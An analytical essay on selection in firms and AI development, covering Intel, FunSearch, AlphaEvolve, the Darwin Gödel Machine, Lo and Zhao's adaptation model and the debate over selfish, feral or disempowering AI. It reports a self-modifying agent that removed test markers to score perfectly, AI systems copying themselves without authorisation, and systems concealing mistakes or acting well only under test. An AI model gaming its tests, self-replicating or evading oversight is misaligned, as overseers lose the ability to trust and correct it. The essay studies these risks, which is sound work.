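Selection can also work on plans inside a single firm. The best-known case is Intel, which Robert Burgelman, a professor of strategy at Stanford, studied in detail. Intel began in 1968 by making memory chips and led that market in the early 1970s, but Japanese firms then took most of it. Meanwhile, Intel had developed the microprocessor, originally for a Japanese calculator maker. Burgelman calls such projects autonomous because they arise outside the strategy that top managers have set.

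Intel allocated its factories' limited capacity by a rule that favoured the products that earned the most per silicon wafer. As competition drove down the price of memory chips, the rule shifted more and more capacity to microprocessors. Middle managers applied it year after year while senior managers still thought of Intel as a memory company. By the time senior managers decided to leave the main memory business in the mid-1980s, memory chips took up only a small part of the firm's production.

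The product lines were the variants, and the capacity rule selected among them. People deliberately chose the rule and designed each chip, but nobody planned the exit that resulted. As with the kettle firm's tested lids, an economist who tracks firms would count all of this as change within one firm, so a large within-firm share can hide a lot of selection among projects.

Intel's rule worked partly because microprocessors became profitable early. A firm that allocated production capacity by last year's profits would give little capacity to a new product that needed three years to find customers. Intel is also only one firm, and people study it because it survived. Similar rules may have led other firms into worse businesses, and Alchian's warning about long-lived firms applies here as well. The case shows that a firm can change its core business without anyone foreseeing it, but not how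 often this happens.

### Factories that adopt AI

A firm that takes up a new technology may improve, grow at its rivals' expense or do neither. Foster and colleagues describe older research which found that plants using advanced technologies were more productive than others, but that adopting them was only weakly linked to *becoming* more productive. The likely reason is that plants that are already productive adopt new technology first. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't raises the same problem.

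Kristina McElheran and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI on manufacturers in a 2025 paper, using United States Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. Productivity and profits fell at first, and gains came later. Older businesses lost the most. About a third of the loss at older plants came from abandoning structured management practices, like those the consultants had taught the Indian weavers. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster afterwards.

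Neither side of the argument about inertia would expect the whole pattern. Hannan and Freeman would expect older firms to suffer early losses after a change to basic technology, while a believer in adaptation would expect the later gains. The figures for early adopters leave out plants that closed, so they may understate the risk of adoption. The shares of productivity change attributed to learning and selection would also depend on when one measured them. In the first few years, change within the adopting plants would lower the industry's productivity, and any rise would have to come from other plants or from closures. A few years later, the adopting plants could account for much of the improvement.

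## How fast is adaptation when an AI system directs its own search?

AI systems can also do the searching themselves. Since 2023, researchers have built several that alter computer programs, test the altered versions and base further changes on those that score well. They all combine directed variation with selection, but in different ways.

### Programs that rewrite programs

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system built mainly at Google DeepMind that looks for programs that solve mathematical problems. The user supplies a function that scores any candidate, and usually a program skeleton with one crucial part left open. FunSearch picks two earlier programs, favouring short ones with high scores, and gives them to a language model, which writes a third. It discards programs that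 crash or give invalid answers and stores the rest in separate groups called islands. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

In FunSearch, the steps that store, copy and delete programs are selection, and the step that writes new ones is variation. The variation is partly directed, because the language model has learned from human code and sees two earlier programs in order of their scores. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model uses little knowledge of the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". Their results took about a million proposals. One result concerned cap sets, which are collections of points, no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. Only 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 points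 in eight dimensions.

The proposals were apparently better than blind ones, though. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that searches using random mutation failed to find the same admissible sets, which are building blocks for large cap sets. This is only suggestive, because people design the possible mutations for each problem, and a poor design could also explain the failure.

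People supplied some of the direction too. FunSearch first raised the best known lower bound on the growth of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program's output and restricted the search to symmetrical sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the gain came after they narrowed the search.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, divides the work similarly. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model "mutates" the better programs, and an evaluator, typically written by the user, serves as the fitness function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only top-ranked correct programs enter the database and the ranking also protects diversity. Writing a good evaluator can be the slow part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using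 AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would steer it to valid solutions.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It begins with one agent, a language model with software that lets it read, edit and run code. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The system tests this child and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on one benchmark, up from 20% for the original. The language model never changed, so the gain came from better editing tools and from procedures such as making several attempts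 at a problem.

The variation here is strongly directed, but it still sometimes made agents worse, and in the best agent's line of descent a child scored lower than its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56. Results were worse without the archive, when each agent could build only on the latest version, and also when the original agent made all the changes. Both selection and the agents' growing skill at changing themselves therefore seem to have contributed. Hodgson and Knudsen's question of how an acquired trait could alter the right instructions doesn't arise here, because the agent edits its instructions directly.

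Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that in some later systems, such as Hyperagents, agents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure calculated over a clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). Like a Baldwinian algorithm, it can therefore favour an agent for its potential.

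### A bet on next year's kettles

These experiments don't show how much faster a population adapts when its members direct their own search than when it relies on competition between them. The economist Andrew Lo and his MIT colleague Chaoyi Zhao have tried to answer this question with a mathematical model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). The model describes a population of abstract individuals, which can be treated as shops.

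Suppose each shop in a kettle chain decides every January whether to stock electric or stovetop kettles. Only one kind sells that year, and it is the same kind across the country. Each shop that chose it opens a second shop, and the rest close. Let f be the fraction of a chain's shops that stock electric kettles, and p the probability that electric kettles sell in a given year.

A chain that stocked only electric kettles would double in every electric year and vanish in the first stovetop year. A chain grows fastest in the long run when f = p. If p is 0.60, a chain with f = 0.60 grows by 20% in electric years and shrinks by 20% in stovetop years. Over a typical ten years, six of them electric, it grows from 100 shops to 122, while a chain with f = 0.40 shrinks from 100 to 54.

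What a chain loses by having the wrong f is its growth regret. Lo and Zhao define this as the difference between the best possible average growth and the chain's own, with growth measured as a natural logarithm:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the true probabilities from those the chain in effect bets on. With p = 0.60 and f = 0.40, it is 0.081 a year. It is zero only if f = p, and near that point it grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a chain that closes half the gap removes about three quarters of its regret.

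In Lo and Zhao's example, p has been 0.40 for a long time and then jumps permanently to 0.60. Almost every individual belongs to a lineage with f = 0.40, which was right before the jump. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has f = 0.60 and keeps it. The population's regret depends only on the average f.

### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population can adapt. With selection alone, which they call Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The adapted lineage gains on the other by a factor of 1.5 in each electric year and loses by the same factor in each stovetop year. To cut the population's regret to 1% of its initial value, the average gap must fall to about a tenth, so the adapted lineage has to grow from one in 10,000 to about nine in ten. That requires 29 more electric years than stovetop years. Electric years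 outnumber stovetop years by an average of two per decade, so this takes about 145 years.

In the Lamarckian version, the maladapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes the improvement on. With λ = 0.10, f rises from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438, and after 22 generations regret has fallen to 1%.

In the agent-directed version, the maladapted lineage also generates n variants of its behaviour each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. With a single variant and ρ = 0.5, the gap typically shrinks by about a third each generation, and regret reaches 1% in 6.2 generations on average.

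The adaptation rate is the speed at which regret shrinks in the long run. Δ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage, here 0.081. G is the average amount by which the best variant reduces the logarithm of the gap.

| Arrangement | Adaptation rate | In the example | Generations to 1% of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
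| Selection, learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 6.2 |

Lo and Zhao prove that the rates come in this order whenever λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in the example. Adding search always raises the rate, so the condition matters only for whether learning is faster than selection.

The rates for selection and learning in the table differ by 30%, but the times differ by a factor of more than six. Most of the difference in times comes from waiting for a very rare lineage to become common. If half the population had been well adapted from the start, selection alone would have needed 40 generations and learning about 20. The example therefore exaggerates the advantage of learning in any industry where a good practice is already fairly widespread.

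The condition on λ is also a poor guide to how long adaptation takes. With λ = 0.05, learning fails the condition but still reduces regret to 1% in 46 generations, because the rare lineage doesn't have to grow first. With λ = 0.01, this takes 223 generations even though selection is still operating, compared with 145 for selection without learning.

### Why selection weakens

Learning makes the two lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them. The adapted lineage starts with an advantage of 0.081 a generation, but only about 0.02 is left once the other lineage has closed half the gap. With λ = 0.10, the advantage disappears so quickly that the adapted lineage typically grows from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 and then stops gaining. Nearly everybody ends up with the right behaviour, almost always by learning it rather than by descending from those who had it first.

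With λ = 0.01, the advantage lasts longer but still fades before the adapted lineage becomes common. This is the hiding effect that Mayley described in animals, except that these individuals also pass on what they learn. In Price equation terms, almost all of the change happens within lineages.

When an AI system directs its own search, selection still occurs, but the evaluator, rather than the market, selects among the variants, as the kettle firm did among its four lids.

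### How much search is worthwhile

More variants always speed up adaptation in the model, but each additional variant helps less than the one before. In the example, five variants a generation reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty reduce it to about 3.7. No number of variants could reduce the time below three generations, because no variant can close more than half the gap. If a single variant could reach the target (ρ = 1), 10,000 variants would nearly always reach it in one generation.

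Lo and Zhao mention a run of roughly that size. In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. They treat it as a case where speed mattered more than cost. For an agent that wants to keep costs down, the best number is much smaller. If a variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning and λ is 0.10, the best number is nine when ρ = 1, five when ρ = 0.5 and three when ρ = 0.2. Oddly, the agent should search less when the problem is harder, because each attempt then achieves less. Applying this requires knowing ρ, and it isn't obvious how to measure ρ for a real problem.

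### Searching for the wrong thing

In the model, the evaluator must be able to tell which variant is closest to the right behaviour, even if the agent doesn't know what that behaviour is. This assumption is reasonable for cap sets, since anybody can check whether three points lie in a line, but much less so for a kettle maker, because no test shows exactly what customers will want.

Lo and Zhao therefore consider an evaluator whose target is the wrong value of f. They prove that the agent approaches the wrong value just as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and that it gets there sooner with more variants. The agent keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true regret levels off above zero. As an example, they describe a descendant agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was being tested for claiming to use tools it hadn't used. It earned a perfect score by removing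 the markers that the test relied on.

The population as a whole recovers, but only through selection. The adapted lineage, still at f = 0.60, slowly outgrows the other at a rate that depends on how wrong the target is. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.60, the maladapted lineage's regret falls from 0.081 to about 0.005 within about ten generations. The adapted lineage's advantage is then only 0.005 a generation, so correction by selection is about 16 times slower than it would be against a lineage that had stayed at 0.40. It takes nearly 1,900 generations to reduce regret to 1% of its initial value, compared with 145 for a population that never searched.

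By generation 145, the population that aimed at 0.55 has lost much less growth than the one that relied on selection. Both eventually lose the same amount, because nearly all the survivors in each descend from the one in 10,000 who had the right behaviour at the start. Competition also corrects large errors in the target fastest. If the evaluator had aimed at 0.35, the searchers would have been worse off than if they had never moved, but competition would have removed them faster.

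Correction also requires somebody who is right and doesn't use the faulty evaluator. If every chain bought the same evaluator and followed it to 0.55, selection would have no differences to act on, and the error would be permanent. This resembles Gavetti and Levinthal's industry in which all the managers share the same picture. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly concludes that training a language model on its own output can at best produce a copy of the model, so any improvement requires checking it against something outside the model. Customers can provide that check for firms, as long as the firms still differ. If the evaluator's target is what a principal actually wants, rather than a mistake, selection works the same way, but it is unclear whether its result should count as a correction.

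### What the model assumes

The paper is a preprint dated 20 November 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive several results and prepare drafts, which they then reviewed. The main figures, such as the 29 extra electric years, are easy to check by hand, so the bigger doubt is how well the model describes real search.

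The model assumes that every variant moves towards the target, but Zhang and colleagues' agents sometimes got worse, and most of FunSearch's million proposals led to no improvement. If a variant were as likely to move away from the target as towards it, the gap would typically shrink by 14% instead of 34% with one variant a generation, barely better than the 10% from learning alone. With ten variants, about five would go the right way and the evaluator would pick the best of them, so the population would adapt nearly as fast as with five well-directed variants. A good evaluator can make up for poor direction, as long as a fair share of the variants help. In a space of programs, where there are many more ways to go wrong than right, that share may be tiny, and better direction would then matter much more than the model implies.

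Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, which biases the comparison against selection when the right behaviour is absent at the start. In their model, selection alone can then do nothing. But if one in 10,000 of the maladapted lineage switched to 0.60 by chance in each generation, the population would reach Lo and Zhao's starting point after one generation. Further switches would add to the adapted lineage while it was still rare, so selection would take about 110 generations instead of 145. The industry in which every chain had followed the same faulty evaluator would also recover through mutation, though very slowly.

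The model may instead understate how fast AI systems can adapt, because λ, ρ, the number of variants and the evaluator stay fixed across generations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, gains tapered off when the agent making the changes didn't improve, which suggests that improving that agent helped. The model's unit of time is also the generation, which varies a good deal in length. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds in about two weeks. At that pace, 6.2 generations would take roughly a day. Shops that can expand only once a year would need 145 years for their 145 generations.

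For firms, the most important assumption is that no firm's success depends on what the others do. In the example, f = 0.60 remains the best choice however many chains adopt it. In a real market, if most shops stocked electric kettles, those kettles would get cheaper, and the few shops with stovetop kettles might do well even in a poor year for stovetop kettles. The best choice would then change because of the search itself, as it does in Go when players prepare replies to a popular opening, and searching faster could just mean chasing the best choice faster. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which models AI systems that design their successors, has a similar limitation, since its AIs neither communicate nor adjust their designs in response to one another.

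A companion preprint, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), does include interaction, but between AI systems and people. Lo and Zhao suppose that AI systems which share the same technology sometimes fail together, and that people then choose which ones to restore. Selection can then favour systems that help people, even if helping takes resources the systems could have used to copy themselves. This works only if people can tell which systems have helped, and only while the systems can't easily restore themselves.

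## Is AI development closer to breeding or to natural selection?

People who choose which failed AI systems to restore, as in Lo and Zhao's companion model, act like animal breeders. Breeders made dogs tame by choosing which ones had puppies. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics also change a population, but against their aims, they have made bacteria harder to kill. Both changes came from selection, so knowing that AI systems evolve by selection doesn't tell us whether they will be more like the dogs or the bacteria.

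### Why selection might favour selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competing AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary because developers build them from different algorithms and data. New systems resemble older ones because they adapt or learn from them. Some are more accurate, cheaper or harder to get rid of than others, so people keep and copy them more often. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, as it usually does among animals. Animals do help relatives, and partners who can return the favour, but he thinks advanced AI systems would have little to gain from helping people.

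He imagines companies that give AI agents a goal and some limits. Some agents must never break the law, while others need only avoid getting caught. Agents with the looser rule have more options, so they will usually earn slightly more, and the companies that use them will grow at the expense of the rest. Lawbreaking agents could then become common even if most companies would rather not use them.

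By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An AI system that says "ouch!" or begs its owner not to switch it off counts as selfish, because people are then more likely to keep it. So does one that automates a job and leaves people out of work. On such a broad definition, successful systems are almost guaranteed to be somewhat selfish, because whatever spreads must have something that helps it spread. But the alarming conclusion that AI systems will protect themselves and seek power against people's wishes requires selfishness in a narrower sense.

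Developers could try to avoid this by not building selfish systems, but in an appendix Hendrycks gives several reasons to doubt that they will succeed. A system that understands how its developers are testing it can behave well until the test is over. A developer that removes selfish traits may make its systems less competitive, and other developers can still build selfish ones. People may also come to depend on a system before they notice the problem, and by then it would be too late to start again, just as it would be too late to start the internet again.

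He then drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He thinks nearly all industrial AI development is easily interpreted as natural selection, because developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. In support, he quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself".

### Degrees of Darwinism

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's work to argue the opposite. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places populations along several dimensions, including how accurately members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how far success depends on a member's own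 features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves without variation. Empires and most firms are marginal because they grow without clearly having offspring.

Selection can still be important in cases that are marginal in this sense. When kettle maker A outgrew B, the average kettle became cheaper even though neither firm had offspring. So we need to ask how each departure from the standard case affects selection.

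Engineers make large, planned changes to AI systems, sometimes replacing a whole design, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. This difference matters if a harmful trait has to build up over many generations. Animal breeders estimate the build-up with the formula R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference that their offspring keep, and R is the resulting change in the average.

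Suppose that AI models hide their mistakes in 10% of cases on average, and that customers unwittingly prefer models that hide them in 15% of cases, because these look more reliable. The difference, S, is 5 percentage points. If new models inherit 80% of this difference, the average rises by 4 points a generation and reaches 30% after five generations of equally strong selection. If developers rebuild so much that new models inherit only 10% of it, the average reaches 12.5% over the same five generations.

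Which figure is more realistic depends on how much developers carry over from one model to the next. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures, data and training environments. Neither he nor Boudry and Friederich estimate how much of a trait like concealment is passed on this way, though their disagreement about large leaps depends on it.

Another difference is that developers borrow from one another. Animals inherit from one or two parents, while an AI model may combine ideas from a dozen rival models, especially if some developers publish theirs. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" as these lines of descent mix. That is true if the unit of analysis is the model. If it is a technique, such as a training method, borrowing is how the technique reproduces, and selection can be very fast. Borrowing speeds up evolution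 in bacteria too. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation.

### What the breeder wants

Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting, arguing that even if variation were random, intelligent selectors would make "all the difference" to which traits become common. Breeders of many kinds of dogs wanted meek, obedient animals, and often killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions held throughout, yet selection produced the opposite of selfishness. Developers can similarly retrain or withdraw AI systems that deceive people or resist instructions.

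They accept that genes can be "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, in which a gene acts as if it were trying to make copies of itself. But they think that describing a cocker spaniel's genes as tricking breeders into copying them by producing irresistible ears adds nothing to the ordinary explanation, which is that people like the ears. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's broad definition, although it doesn't show that AI systems can't become selfish in the narrower sense.

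For Boudry and Friederich, the test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems count as domesticated because people decided which ones to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight changes and competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because an army could breed AI systems for killing, as some people have bred dogs for fighting.

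Breeders can also fail to get what they want if a clever system hides its true aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also argue that, on a Darwinian account, deception would have to increase slightly in each generation without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

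That reply doesn't cover systems that do well on a test but have no aims to hide. The descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers used to catch it had a perfect score, so a developer who chose by score would have copied it. Repeated over many generations, such choices could favour behaviour that only looks honest over honest behaviour. Whether this happens depends on how often developers check for something other than the score.

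### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

Competition might lead developers to choose dangerous systems knowingly. Boudry and Friederich respond that air travel and nuclear power became safer while companies competed to sell them. Airlines have strong reasons to avoid accidents, because passengers care about safety and regulators and courts can punish carelessness. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Some early critics predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards, but nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting its accidents.

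These cases show that competition doesn't always make risky technology more dangerous. But in both industries, outsiders could identify failures and hold companies responsible for them. A plane crash is hard to hide, and its victims include customers. Reactor regulators could concentrate on a few well-understood faults, such as loss of coolant. Some analysts think the rules became strict enough to hold back the nuclear industry, which suggests that regulation improved safety at least as much as competition did.

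Boudry and Friederich concede that some features of AI could make it harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators would have to anticipate many more ways for it to fail, and its engineers often can't explain what it does. They reply that its wide use will also expose it to many kinds of tests and rules, and that breeders got by for centuries without understanding inheritance. They also mention that new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. People who eat a poisonous potato soon find out, but a company might use an AI system for years before encountering the circumstances in which it fails.

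### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone setting it up.

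The ecosystem scenario has a small-scale precedent in Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites, though nobody had planned either. Tierra shows what uncontrolled copying can produce, but because it ran in a closed environment, it doesn't show that AI systems could keep copying themselves on other people's computers.

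In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three warn that evolvable AI could evolve much faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Lo and Zhao's model supports the claim about speed, but speed doesn't determine the direction of evolution. Inherited learning and design would bring systems to the breeder's target sooner in a breeder scenario, and would help systems copy themselves in an ecosystem scenario.

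Speed makes a breeder's mistakes harder to catch. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a company that inspected its agents once a month would let about 170 rounds pass between inspections.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry defended the comparison between AI development and domestication. Quillette published a version of his response in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people set the coding tests that decide which of its agents have offspring. He is right about that system, though in some later ones agents can edit the procedure by which they change themselves, so people control less of the process.

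Boudry also disagrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about whether AI systems will stay controllable as they become more capable. Breeders have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect control, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which according to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry closes the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence by his own earlier standards, because he and Friederich described a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and expected developers to have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation.

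The critics also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and users may then favour models that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred for different purposes. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish. That seems right where users want different things, but variety wouldn't remove a trait that nearly all users reward, such as sounding more certain than the evidence justifies. Boudry compares users with bad aims to tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. His example shows that a product can harm millions of people even when people deliberately chose each of its features.

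### Who controls reproduction?

These writers do agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich say that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied and competed for computing power and money, selection could produce the selfishness that Hendrycks fears. They call such systems "feral", like domestic animals that have escaped and breed on their own. Feral systems that were intelligent enough might plan their own evolution instead of evolving blindly. That would do little to reduce the danger, because if different lineages planned for different things, those that planned to spread would outnumber the others, as the kettle maker with ambitious managers outgrew the one whose managers wanted a quiet life.

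The breeding view is reassuring only if people keep control of how AI systems reproduce. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite research in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and other research in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution. A perfect copy adds no variation, so a system that merely copied itself would be like an ordinary computer virus. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can already make heritable changes to their own code, under supervision. Researchers have thus separately demonstrated the two main abilities that feral evolution requires. Systems would also need to combine these abilities over many generations and keep finding computers to run on.

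Even while people keep control, they may not know what they are breeding. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare disasters hard to find. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would find no failure about 90% of the time, yet the system would fail about 100 times in ten million customer tasks. A breeder who tested ten such systems would probably see about nine pass, and would have no reason to prefer one of those to another.

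In his response, Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a global catastrophe. His opponents stress that any incomplete attempt to remove such systems favours those best at escaping.

An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose a million copies of a feral program double every week and defenders delete 60% of them, so the number falls by a fifth each week. One copy in 10,000 belongs to a variant that defenders delete half as often, so the variant grows by 40% a week. The total falls for 16 weeks, to about 50,000, and the defenders seem to be winning. By week 17 most of the surviving copies belong to the variant and the total is rising again. If the defenders learn to recognise the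 variant before then, they can reverse its growth. The outcome depends on whether defenders keep adapting faster than the programs do. Decades of experience with viruses that people wrote may be a poor guide to programs that can rewrite themselves.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", and Boudry agrees with them that governments should probably ban AI agents that reproduce on their own. In *Reply to Boudry*, the three add that governments should plan for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible, because the harm could include the collapse of society. This seems too strong as a general rule, since experts disagree about the worst outcome of many technologies. The ban doesn't depend on that rule, though, and would be worth having even if the danger were small, because few companies need products that copy themselves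 without permission.

Regulators would also need to know when a system was approaching the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to look for this. It would have to cover both the model and the software around it, since a model that can't copy itself on its own might be able to when connected to tools that can rent computers and run code.

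### Competition among breeders

Even if people fully control how AI systems reproduce, as breeders do with dogs, selection can still act on the developers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about AI models to the forces that determine whether an organism survives. These groups can want different things, and a developer that loses its customers will soon be unable to keep choosing models.

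In a hypothetical example, two AI developers each start with half the market. One withdraws any model that hides its mistakes, which delays its releases, and it grows by 10% a year. The other releases whichever model customers like best and grows by 25% a year. After ten years the second developer has 78% of the market, and most of the models in use hide their mistakes, even though people chose every model and neither company changed its standards.

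Boudry and Friederich could answer that customers and regulators will punish the second developer, as they punish careless airlines. If so, the careful developer will grow faster and the result will reverse. But someone outside the companies would have to find the hidden mistakes and trace them to a particular model, which is harder than noticing a plane crash. The argument from competition is the strongest part of Hendrycks's case. It holds even if he blurs breeding with blind selection, because competition influences which breeders are still choosing traits ten years later.

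## Does selection still matter when those who direct AI foresee competition?

The developer that withdrew models for hiding their mistakes had only 22% of the market after ten years, but neither company in that example reacted to the other. Real managers would notice their share falling in the first year, and good ones would foresee it. They might drop the policy, look for customers who value it, or ask the government to impose it on their rival too. The effect of foresight on selection is easier to see if we leave concealment aside and assume that every AI system does exactly what its principal wants.

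### Losing influence to obedient systems

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their societies even if each AI system followed its instructions. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human wants today, partly because people vote and shop, but also because these systems depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did most of this work, firms and governments would have less reason to give people what they want.

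Competition matters because it pushes those who direct AI to delegate decisions to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make many business decisions faster and better than people. The systems can also work without rest, firms can copy them cheaply, and no minimum wage applies to them. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. States would face similar pressure from rival states in defence, economic policy and diplomacy. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* also predicts that competition will push people to hand over important decisions, but the main danger it describes is that the AI systems become selfish.

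Suppose a kettle maker's board takes two months to approve a new lid, while a rival's AI system approves one in a day. The board hands the decision to an AI system, which picks lids that sell, and profits rise as the board intended. But if every employer hands over every decision, people may have no wages to spend on kettles, even though no single board chose that result.

Some critics doubt that delegating decisions to AI leads to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and rules. It accepts that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to weaker institutions, but counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The argument therefore depends on what counts as "realistic". The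 kettle maker's board could formally reverse its decision about lids at any time, but it may never do so if that would mean losing its market.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this gradual scenario and one other, points to another weakness in such scenarios, their assumption that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled after the systems had learned to choose lids, firms might settle into delegating some decisions and making the rest themselves.

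The change may also begin before anyone delegates fully. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that competition will probably involve teams of humans and AI assistants before it involves autonomous agents. If these teams' work reflects different values from the work of people alone, but the teams outcompete them by being more efficient, economically important work could drift away from human values even while people are involved in all of it.

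Principals with obedient, well-informed AI systems could ask them whether delegating will end badly. The answers would help with dangers a principal can avoid alone. But if delegation is harmless when one firm does it and harmful when every firm does, a firm that knows this still loses sales by holding back, so only joint action can solve the problem.

People might also keep their influence by owning shares in the firms that delegate, or through governments that tax those firms and pay citizens an income. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the essayist Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners started the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They argue that redistribution moves the problem to the state. A government funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do now, while its citizens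 depend more on it. These arguments show that neither remedy is certain to work, but not that both would fail. Governments have so far usually needed their citizens' taxes and labour, so there is little evidence about how a democracy would behave without them.

### A tenth of firms delegate

Kulveit and colleagues describe the effect of competition as selection, writing that "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." In a hypothetical industry, firms producing a tenth of the output have delegated all their decisions to AI systems, and their output grows by 10% a year relative to that of the other firms. They would produce half of the industry's output after about 23 years.

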